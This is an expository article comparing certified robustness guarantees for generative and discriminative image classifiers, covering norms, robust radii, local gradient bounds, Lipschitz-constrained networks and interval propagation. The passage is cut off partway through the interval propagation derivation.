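# Certified robustness for individual inputs: generative and discriminative classifiers compared

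## What a guarantee for a single input says, and the two kinds of classifier

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that seeks proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same when someone alters the input slightly. An instance-specific guarantee is such a proof for one input, for example that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the label of a particular photograph. How the proof works depends on the kind of classifier. Discriminative classifiers, the usual kind in image recognition, map an image directly to class scores. Generative classifiers contain a model of each class and pick the class whose model best accounts for the image. Several researchers have expected generative classifiers to be harder to fool, and guarantees for single inputs are one way to test this.

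A computer represents a greyscale image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier turns the list into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small, often invisible alteration to an image can change the output. By changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, Carlini and Wagner made images that were mislabelled by a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

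The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets three conditions for an adversarial example. The altered image lies within a stated distance of the original, a person would put both in the same class, and the classifier labels the original correctly but the altered image wrongly. The second condition excludes real changes of content, such as adding strokes to a 3 until it becomes an 8, where the classifier should change its answer. The guarantees rely on distance alone because nobody has a formula for human judgement.

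### Measuring a change

Three measures of distance, called norms, are common. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel. If someone alters a three-pixel image from brightness (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), the changes are 0, +0.3 and −0.4, so the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

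The more pixels an image has, the more its L2 and L-infinity distances can differ. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2. A guarantee of radius 1 in L2 therefore covers L-infinity changes of only up to 1/28, about 0.036. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness range. A radius means little unless its norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner also note that no norm matches human perception of similarity perfectly.

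### The robust radius, and bounds from either side

The robust radius of an image x is the size of the smallest change δ that alters the classifier's answer f:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ is still a valid image.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) state the problem in nearly this form in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, counting a tie between the top two scores as a change. They then prove the first instance-specific guarantee. They call the minimisation intractable because it is typically non-convex, meaning that a search can get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest.

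A very simple classifier escapes the difficulty. Give the three pixels above the weights 1, 2 and 2, add up the weighted brightnesses and subtract 1.5. If the result is positive the answer is "bright", otherwise "dark". The image scores 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 1.5. This is its margin, the gap between the predicted class and its rival. The cheapest way to bring the margin down to zero depends on the norm:

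| Norm | Smallest change that brings the score to zero | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.17, −0.33, −0.33) | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 |
| L0 | (0, 0, −0.75) | 1 pixel |

The L2 figure is the distance from a point to a plane: the margin, 1.5, divided by the length of the weight vector, 3.

In a deep network nobody can read the radius off the weights like this, so researchers use attacks and proofs to bound it. An attack searches for a small change that alters the answer. If darkening all three pixels by 0.35 turns the answer to "dark", the robust radius in L-infinity is at most 0.35, which is the attack distance. A proof gives a lower bound. If no pixel moves by more than r, the score can fall by at most (1 + 2 + 2)r = 5r, so every change smaller than 0.3 is harmless. Someone who knows only that no weight exceeds 2 can still prove that the score falls by at most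 6r, which gives a certified radius of 0.25. This radius is valid but smaller than the true value of 0.3.

Tightness is how close the certified radius comes to the robust radius. The robust radius is usually unknown, so the practical comparison is with the attack distance. In the example, the certified radius is 0.25 and the attack distance is 0.35, a ratio of 71 per cent. A low ratio can come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares certified radii in L-infinity with the results of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps towards a wrong answer. On MNIST, the attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on attacked images), and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to be provably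 robust. These figures are medians over ten images, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

A failed attack does not prove that an input is robust. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. The robust radii had been small all along, but the earlier attacks had given upper bounds that were too high.

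For some networks the two bounds can meet. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) constructs adversarial examples and proves that no smaller change would work. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tests one network on the whole MNIST test set at an L-infinity distance of 0.1. It finds an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent of the images and proves robustness for all the others. Such exact methods do not scale. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, notes that exact verification is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. It also cites a result that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. Better engineering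 will therefore not remove all the looseness in the bounds for large networks.

### From one image to a test set

A certified radius applies to one image, so comparing classifiers requires a way to summarise results across many images. Suppose a classifier labels four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and labels the fifth incorrectly, with a certified radius of 0.8. Its clean accuracy, the share of unchanged images it labels correctly, is 80 per cent. Its certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This is 40 per cent at r = 0.5 and 20 per cent at r = 0.7.

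The fifth image does not count towards certified accuracy, although its guarantee is valid. The proof shows only that the classifier's answer stays constant, and here that answer is wrong. Certified accuracy also requires the answer to match the true label, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at an L2 radius of 0.5 for a classifier with a clean accuracy of 67 per cent.

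Some papers give an average radius instead. If a wrong answer counts as radius zero, the five images have a mean of 0.38 and a median of 0.3. If the largest radius were 3.9 instead of 0.9, the mean would rise to 0.98 and the median would stay the same. Real distributions tend to have such long tails. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used an exact verifier to estimate the radius of each correctly classified image for 12 MNIST networks. For 11 of them, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, a skewed shape whose mean is always above its median. They left out misclassified images, while other authors count them as zeros, and this choice alone can change an average considerably.

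Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, make a stronger case against the mean certified radius. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is useless, but its robust radius is infinite on every image it gets right, because no change to the image can alter its answer. Their toy example uses randomized smoothing, a method that classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and certifies a larger radius when the vote is more lopsided and there are more copies. The test set has two classes of equal size. With 50 copies per input, the constant classifier has a mean certified radius of 0.565, compared with 0.544 for a classifier that labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input correctly. With 100 copies the constant classifier scores lower (0.750 against 0.756), and with 200 it scores higher again (0.913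 against 0.909). Certified accuracy at several radii is a safer measure, because the constant classifier cannot exceed 50 per cent on this test set at any radius.

Two other figures, robust accuracy and global robustness scores, do not certify single images. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack at a fixed distance. This is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it, and Bosman and colleagues object that it also doesn't show how much further each image could have moved before being misclassified. A global score describes a whole distribution. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) average a certified lower bound over images drawn from a generative model, which they use as a source of test images and not as a classifier. Even a sound average does not give the radius for a particular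 photograph.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Guarantees also differ in what has to be true for them to hold.

- An unconditional proof needs nothing beyond the classifier's own formula and weights. The bound of 0.25 for the three-pixel image is of this type. If the arithmetic is right, no attack will ever succeed inside the radius.
- A proof with a stated error probability rests on random sampling. Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of an image and compute a radius that has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being invalid. The chance lies in the draw of the noise and has nothing to do with the attacker's skill. Somebody who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to ten bad certificates.
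- A proof conditional on an unverified assumption has the form "if this holds, the radius is valid". The guarantee for the analysis-by-synthesis model of Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, presupposes that a numerical search has found the best possible reconstruction of the image. Schott and colleagues report that their search generally comes very close, which is evidence but no proof.

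There is no sharp line between the last kind and plain estimation. Li, Chen and Ho point to CLEVER, a score whose formula comes from a theorem about how fast the classifier's output can change near the image. The rate in that formula is a statistical estimate, and if it is too low, the radius is too large, so they do not count the score as a certified radius.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

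A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, or class scores that play the same part. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the right class scores highest on the training images. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the image is among images of class y, separately for every class. Bayes' rule then turns the models into a decision:

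p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is how common the class is. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y). If the only two classes, 1s and 7s, are equally common, and an image has a likelihood of 0.02 under the model of 7s and 0.005 under the model of 1s, the classifier picks 7 and gives it a probability of 0.8.

The oldest models of this kind are too crude for photographs. Naive Bayes, for instance, treats the pixels of an image as independent of one another once the class is known. Newer ones describe an image through a few hidden variables z, such as slant or stroke width, from which a neural network draws the picture. The exact likelihood then requires a sum over all possible values of z, which is out of reach, and the usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

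log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the model of class y reconstructs the image from likely values of z, and the second penalizes values of z that are unusual under the prior p(z). The ELBO may fall short of the true likelihood by different amounts for different classes, so a guarantee for a classifier built on it applies to the ranking of classes by ELBO, not by exact likelihood.

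Schott and colleagues use cats to illustrate the case for generative classifiers. A model that has learned that cats have four legs and two pointed ears can check whether an image contains them, whereas ordinary networks will confidently label images that look like noise. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) connects this argument to the "off-manifold" conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy. If the conjecture is true, a model of natural images should assign adversarial examples a low likelihood.

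This does not by itself make the classifier robust. If both likelihoods in the example of the 7 are divided by a billion, Bayes' rule still returns "7" with probability 0.8. To detect that the image is improbable, the classifier has to use the likelihoods themselves, for example by rejecting images for which they are low, as Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also propose. The conjecture itself is disputed, and they mention a synthetic counterexample by Gilmer and colleagues, in which the task is to tell two spheres apart.

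Early results are mixed. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found their generative classifiers more robust than discriminative ones on MNIST and on a two-class task using the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. But on all ten classes, two of their fully generative models had clean accuracies below 50 per cent. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) compares a generative classifier with a discriminative one of similar capacity, both trained for robustness. It reports comparable clean and robust accuracy, with an advantage for the generative model when the changes to the input are large.

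These results come from attacks, so they give only upper bounds on the robust radius. A generative classifier might have larger robust radii than a discriminative one without anyone being able to prove it. It might also have a structure that makes proofs easier, even though its radii are no larger. The claim that generative classifiers are more robust should therefore be tested with both attack distances and certified radii.

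## Proofs from how fast a discriminative classifier can change

A discriminative classifier changes its answer only when its margin, the predicted class's lead in score over the closest rival, falls to zero. Dividing the margin by the fastest rate at which it can shrink as the image changes gives a distance within which the answer must stay the same. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee uses this idea, as do the certificates that researchers now compute on ImageNet for networks of up to two billion parameters.

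### The theorem and its proof

Write f_j(x) for the score of class j and c for the predicted class. The gradient ∇f_j(y) lists the slopes of that score at an image y, one for each pixel. The theorem uses the gradient of the gap between two classes, and its largest size among all images within a distance R of x:

G_j(R) = max ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q, over all y with ‖y − x‖_p ≤ R.

The certified radius for x is then

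α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / G_j(R) }.

Here we measure changes to the image in the Lp norm and gradients in the Lq norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. If we measure changes in L2, we also measure gradients in L2. If we measure changes in L-infinity, we measure gradients in L1, the sum of the absolute values of their entries.

The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose a change δ lets class j draw level with class c. The gap f_c − f_j has then fallen from its value at x to zero or below.
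2. Go from x to x + δ in a straight line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total fall is the integral of the slope along the line, so f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≤ ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f_j(x + tδ) − ∇f_c(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.
3. Hölder's inequality states that an inner product ⟨a, b⟩ is at most ‖a‖_q ‖b‖_p. The integral is therefore at most ‖δ‖_p times the largest gradient norm on the line.
4. If δ is no longer than R, the whole line lies inside the ball, where the gradient norm is at most G_j(R). Hence ‖δ‖_p is at least the margin divided by G_j(R).

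The cap follows from step 4, because the gradient bound holds only inside the ball and the proof therefore cannot rule out a wrong answer beyond R. Taking the smallest result over all rival classes covers every possible wrong answer. The argument works for any R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest certified radius.

Choosing R involves a trade-off. Take an image with one rival class, a margin of 1.5 and a gradient bound of G(R) = 1 + 4R. At R = 0.25 the quotient is 1.5/2 = 0.75, but the cap limits the radius to 0.25. At R = 1 the cap is generous, but the quotient is only 1.5/5 = 0.3. The best choice is R = 0.5, where the quotient and the cap are both 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko find this point by binary search, which works because G can only grow with the ball. (Their text has it decreasing in R, evidently a slip.)

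The theorem assumes that the scores have continuous slopes. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, so Hein and Andriushchenko use a smooth approximation to it in their experiments. The guarantee applies whether the change to the input comes from sensor noise or an attacker.

For a linear classifier the bound is exact. In the three-pixel classifier the gradient of the gap is (1, 2, 2) everywhere, so G does not depend on R and the cap has no effect. Dividing the margin of 1.5 by the gradient's L2 norm of 3 gives the exact L2 robust radius, 0.5, and dividing it by the L1 norm of 5 gives the exact L-infinity radius, 0.3.

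Adding a third class shows why the minimum is taken over all rivals. Let s = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ be the weighted brightness, which is 3 for the example image. The scores are s − 1.5 for "bright", 0 for "dark" and 2.7 − s for the new class, "dim". "Bright" leads "dark" by 1.5 and "dim" by 1.8, so "dark" is the runner-up. But the gap to "dim" has gradient (2, 4, 4), with an L2 norm of 6, so it can close twice as fast as the gap to "dark". The theorem gives 1.8/6 = 0.3 for "dim" and 1.5/3 = 0.5 for "dark", so the certified radius is 0.3. Changing the image by (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2), which has length 0.3, brings "dim" level with "bright".

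### Why a local bound beats a global one

A function's Lipschitz constant is its largest gradient norm anywhere, which is the most its output can change per unit change of input. Earlier authors had suggested keeping this global constant small for every class score. A global constant is convenient because one computation covers all images and no search over R is needed.

Hein and Andriushchenko object that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores across large regions and sharp transitions between them. The global constant then describes only the transitions. If the gap in the example above has a slope of 12 at some distant image, the global bound yields a radius of 1.5/12 = 0.125 instead of 0.5. Using a separate constant for each score loosens the bound further. Two scores that rise together at a slope of 5 leave the gap unchanged, but the two slopes alone show only that the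 gap closes at a rate of at most 10.

We still need to compute G_j(R), or at least an upper limit on it. This is manageable for a network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, ⟨u, x⟩, and applies the activation function. If the image moves by at most R in L2, the sum changes by at most R‖u‖. The slope of the activation function rises with the sum, so the slopes at the two ends of this range limit the unit's contribution.

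Suppose a unit has a weighted sum of −0.5 and a weight vector of length 1. If R is 0.2, the sum stays between −0.7 and −0.3 throughout the ball. With the activation from the experiments, the slope then stays between 0.001 and 0.047, so the unit is practically off. A global bound must allow for a slope of up to 1. Hein and Andriushchenko apply such limits to every pair of hidden units and add up the results, using the high end of the range for pairs that increase the gradient and the low end for pairs that reduce it.

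They treat kernel methods similarly. With a Gaussian kernel, a class score is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training image. The squared gradient of a gap becomes a sum over all pairs of training images, and they bound each term separately over the ball. The resulting bound is pessimistic because no single image y can maximise all the terms at once. Computing it is also slow because MNIST's 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion pairs.

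The technique is impractical for deep networks because, according to Hein and Andriushchenko, one has to consider almost every path through the network separately. With 1,024 units per layer, a network with one hidden layer has 1,024 paths from a given pixel to a given score, and about a million pairs of paths. Adding a second hidden layer increases these numbers to about a million paths and a trillion pairs. Later methods avoid this growth by carrying bounds from one layer to the next.

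Also at NIPS 2017, Peck, Roels and colleagues presented *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They derived a bound for each common type of layer (fully connected, convolutional with ReLU, and max-pooling) and passed the estimate backwards, layer by layer, from the output to the input. This let them handle deeper convolutional networks. They found no violations of the bounds on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the bounds were very loose. In the reviews published with the paper (NIPS, 2017), one referee observed that the attack distances were several orders of magnitude larger than the lower bounds. The referee said the attack, a quick one-step method, might partly explain the gap and suggested trying stronger ones.

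### Training for a larger radius

The theorem also shows what to train for, namely large margins and small gradients of the gaps. Ordinary training already enlarges the margins. To reduce the gradients, Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty, the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser:

Ω(f) = (1/nK²) Σ_i Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖².

The sum runs over the n training images and all pairs of the K classes. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λΩ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Adding the same function to every score does not change the classification loss, the classifier's answers or Ω, which contains only differences between classes. A penalty on each score's own Lipschitz constant would restrict the network more than robustness requires.

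The penalty Ω, a proxy for the quantity in the theorem, averages squared slopes at the training images, but the certificate depends on the largest slope in a ball around a test image. A lower penalty therefore does not guarantee a larger certified radius, and in the experiments it did not always produce one.

The results for kernel methods on MNIST illustrate this. Distances are averages in L2:

| Kernel method | Test error | Attack distance | Certified radius |
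|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard regularisation | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

Compared with standard regularisation, the new penalty raised the average attack distance by 63 per cent and slightly reduced the error, but it also lowered the average certified radius. The attack distances are 33 to 69 times the certified radii, so the certificates are too loose to rank the three classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko also attribute the low guarantees to their loose kernel bound.

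For neural networks they used one hidden layer of 1,024 units and compared their Cross-Lipschitz penalty with two standard methods, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). On MNIST, Cross-Lipschitz training increased both the certified radii and the attack distances, with a similar or lower test error. On CIFAR-10, when training included randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured copies of the images, the penalty did well on test error and attack distance but did not significantly improve the certified radii. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, dropout had clearly the lowest test error, with attack distances similar to those of the Cross-Lipschitz network and slightly smaller certified radii.

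For the same networks with standard training, the radius from a global constant was on average 0.48 to 0.69 times the local one on MNIST, and only 0.13 to 0.24 times on CIFAR-10. The claim that local bounds are up to eight times better comes from the lowest of these ratios. The ratio was 0.21 for the MNIST network with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. This fits the design of the penalty, which flattens the gaps around the training images but lets them be steep elsewhere.

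Schott and colleagues quote a mean L2 guarantee of 0.48 on MNIST from Hein and Andriushchenko, who show the average guarantees of their neural networks only in plots. The only 0.48 in their text is the ratio of the global to the local radius for the dropout network on MNIST, and the averages they print for kernel methods are at most 0.058. A mean of 0.48 may be a fair reading of the plots, but it is too uncertain to use as an exact figure when comparing these networks with other classifiers.

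A handful of attacked images suggest that the penalty changed what the classifier responds to, though they can't establish this for the whole test set. To make the classifier read one handwritten 1 as another digit, the attack needed an L2 change of 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. The altered image still looked like a 1 with weight decay or dropout, but with the penalty it lay between a 1 and an 8, and Hein and Andriushchenko consider the new answer, 8, to be correct.

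They also applied the penalty to a residual network with 32 layers on CIFAR-10. Attack distances grew by a factor of two to three, training took ten times as long, and test accuracy fell slightly. They reported no loss in prediction performance in the published abstract, but "no or small loss" in a longer version of the paper. They could not compute certified radii for this network. They left tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem and expected global Lipschitz constants to be too coarse to help.

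### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

That expectation holds for networks trained in the ordinary way. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes fixing the global constant in advance and then training the network to reach large margins despite it. The certificate can then be computed from the scores alone, so it takes no more computation than classifying the image once.

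Its exact form depends on what has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose first that each class score separately has this property, and the image moves by r in L2. The winning score can fall by at most r and a rival's score can rise by at most r, so the gap shrinks by at most 2r. The answer is safe as long as 2r is smaller than the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin / 2.

Now suppose that the whole list of scores, taken as a vector, moves by at most r. The winner can't fall by r while the rival rises by r, because the vector would then have moved by √(r² + r²) = √2 r. The worst it can do is to split the movement, with the winner falling by r/√2 and the rival rising by r/√2. The gap shrinks by at most √2 r, and

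certified radius = margin / √2.

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the margin is 1.4. The certified radius is 0.70 if only the separate scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and 0.99 if the whole score vector does. If the vector's constant is L, the scores can move L times as far, so the divisor is also multiplied by L. Brau and colleagues state the rule for other norms too. In L-infinity the divisor is 2L, because a change of size r in that norm can move every component by r at once.

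In an ordinary network, the margin alone does not measure robustness, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing the decisions, and hence the robust radii. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

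For two classes, a global Lipschitz constant of 1 is compatible with a perfectly tight certificate, even though Hein and Andriushchenko's argument about sharp transitions might seem to rule this out. Let the score be the distance from the image to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value is exactly the robust radius. Finding such a score through training is hard. Where the trained score rises more slowly than the distance, the certificate is smaller than the robust radius.

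### How orthogonal layers keep the constant at 1

A deep network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For ten layers, this bound is 1,024 if each layer has a constant of 2, but only 1 if each has a constant of 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU have a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the L2 constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

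Dividing W by its largest singular value reduces the constant to 1, but the layer then shrinks signals in directions with smaller singular values. If a second singular value is 0.5 after the division, ten such layers can reduce a signal in that direction to about a thousandth of its size, and the margin may shrink with it. An orthogonal matrix, meaning one where WᵀW is the identity, has singular values that are all 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. In a network of orthogonal layers, the bound on the constant can be tight, and differences between images can reach the output without shrinking.

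Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal by itself. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity pulls the weights towards orthogonality. In practice the result is only close to orthogonal, so the constant of 1 is no longer strict.
- A formula can turn any matrix θ of free parameters into an orthogonal one. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ does this. For two-by-two matrices it produces a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
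- The training algorithm can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices. Each step multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so W never leaves the set.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, are harder to make orthogonal. One method uses the Fourier transform to split a convolution into one matrix per spatial frequency, then applies a formula that makes each matrix orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips the sign of its values. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function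 takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which cannot increase any distance.

Training must also produce large margins. At an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, an image counts towards certified accuracy only if the correct class leads by more than 0.14 × √2 = 0.20. At a radius of 1, the lead must exceed 1.41. The usual loss functions therefore penalise correct answers whose margin is too small for the target radius. Without such training, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would still give valid certificates, but their radii would be close to zero.

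### Results in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt has the highest figures in Hu and colleagues' comparison at most radii. Its main predecessor is BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues that uses the Fourier method. On CIFAR-10, with radii in L2 and all accuracies in per cent, the results are:

| Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
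|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The generated images come from a diffusion model, which here only supplies additional training data. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large radius:

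| Network | Generated training images | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 86 million parameters | yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's gain of eight percentage points at radius 1 over LiResNet, an older network from the same research group, is large, but LipNeXt has about forty times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of three points over BRONet trained without generated images. The lead over BRONet trained with generated images is half a point.

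These radii are small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only 0.65 on the 0-to-255 scale, and a change of 108/255 moves each by about 2.

Preparing a network for larger radii lowers its clean accuracy. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57 to 41 per cent when it was prepared for radius 1 instead of 36/255. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 2022 network AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, 49.0 per cent, but its clean accuracy is 71.6 per cent. Determining how much of this loss is unavoidable requires general theorems about accuracy and robustness.

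The best CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.7 per cent of the images correctly but certifies only 55.8 per cent at 108/255. For the images it classifies correctly but does not certify, either the certificate is too small or the prediction does change within that distance. Certified accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases, so attacks are still needed.

### What holds these networks back

Larger models improve certified accuracy only when they have enough training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set, and adding generated images reversed it. The benefit of each additional image also shrinks as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite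 a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 kept rising as the network got wider, from 22.9 per cent at width 1,024 to 30.0 per cent at width 4,096. Extra depth soon stopped helping, with 26.9 per cent at 64 layers and 26.8 at 128. Hu and colleagues are optimistic about further scaling, and the width results support them, at least up to the sizes they tried.

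The need for a finite Lipschitz constant also limits the choice of architecture. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another and have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Researchers have also only partly established which functions the constraint excludes. Some architectures with a constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant as closely as desired, but the known proofs cover only a single output, and a classifier with many classes has many outputs.

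Finally, the program that computes the certificate can be wrong even when the theorem is correct. The certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant, so an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. The power method, a popular way to calculate the largest singular value, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too low. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above. They also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration the code certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test set at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

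LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates the matrix exponential with a few terms of a series, and the small errors gradually make its matrices less orthogonal. Hu and colleagues correct this once per pass through the training data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic throughout training. The guarantee is unconditional in exact arithmetic, but in a running program it also requires a check on rounding errors.

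## Proofs by calculating bounds through a discriminative network

The largest gradient in a ball is hard to compute for a deep network, and a global Lipschitz constant gives useful radii only for networks designed around it. Other methods bound the network's values instead of its slopes. A program called a verifier calculates, layer by layer, a lower bound on the margin over all images within a radius ε of the original. If this bound is above zero, no change of size ε or less can alter the label. Most verifiers measure changes in L-infinity, because each pixel can then vary by up to ε in either direction, independently of the other pixels.

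A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to compare the methods. Its margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.5,

and the input is x = 1, where the margin is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For all x above 0, the two ReLU terms differ by exactly 1, so the margin stays at 0.5. Between 0 and −1 it falls with a slope of 1, and below −1 it stays at −0.5. It reaches zero at x = −0.5, so the robust radius is 1.5. With a single input, L2 and L-infinity distances are the same.

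The slope-based certificates give radii smaller than 1.5. The hidden layer turns x into the pair (x + 1, x), which stretches distances by a factor of √2. The output layer subtracts one unit from the other, which can stretch distances by another factor of √2. The product of the layer norms is therefore 2, and the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Multiplying the norms is exact only if both layers stretch fully at the same time, but the hidden layer moves both units in the same direction, and the output layer stretches most when they move in opposite directions.

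The local gradient theorem does better, with a best certified radius of 1.0. The slope is zero within a distance of 1, so only the cap limits the radius there. A larger ball includes the part with slope 1. The theorem then applies this slope over the whole distance, although the margin is flat for the first unit, so the quotient is only 0.5.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation gives every unit in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. For the lowest value of a weighted sum, it combines the low ends of inputs with positive weights and the high ends of inputs with negative weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. If x lies within r of 1, and r is below 1, the steps are:

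1. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 2 − r and 2 + r.
2. ReLU(x) lies between 1 − r and 1 + r.
3. The margin is at least (2 − r) − (1 + r) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 2r.

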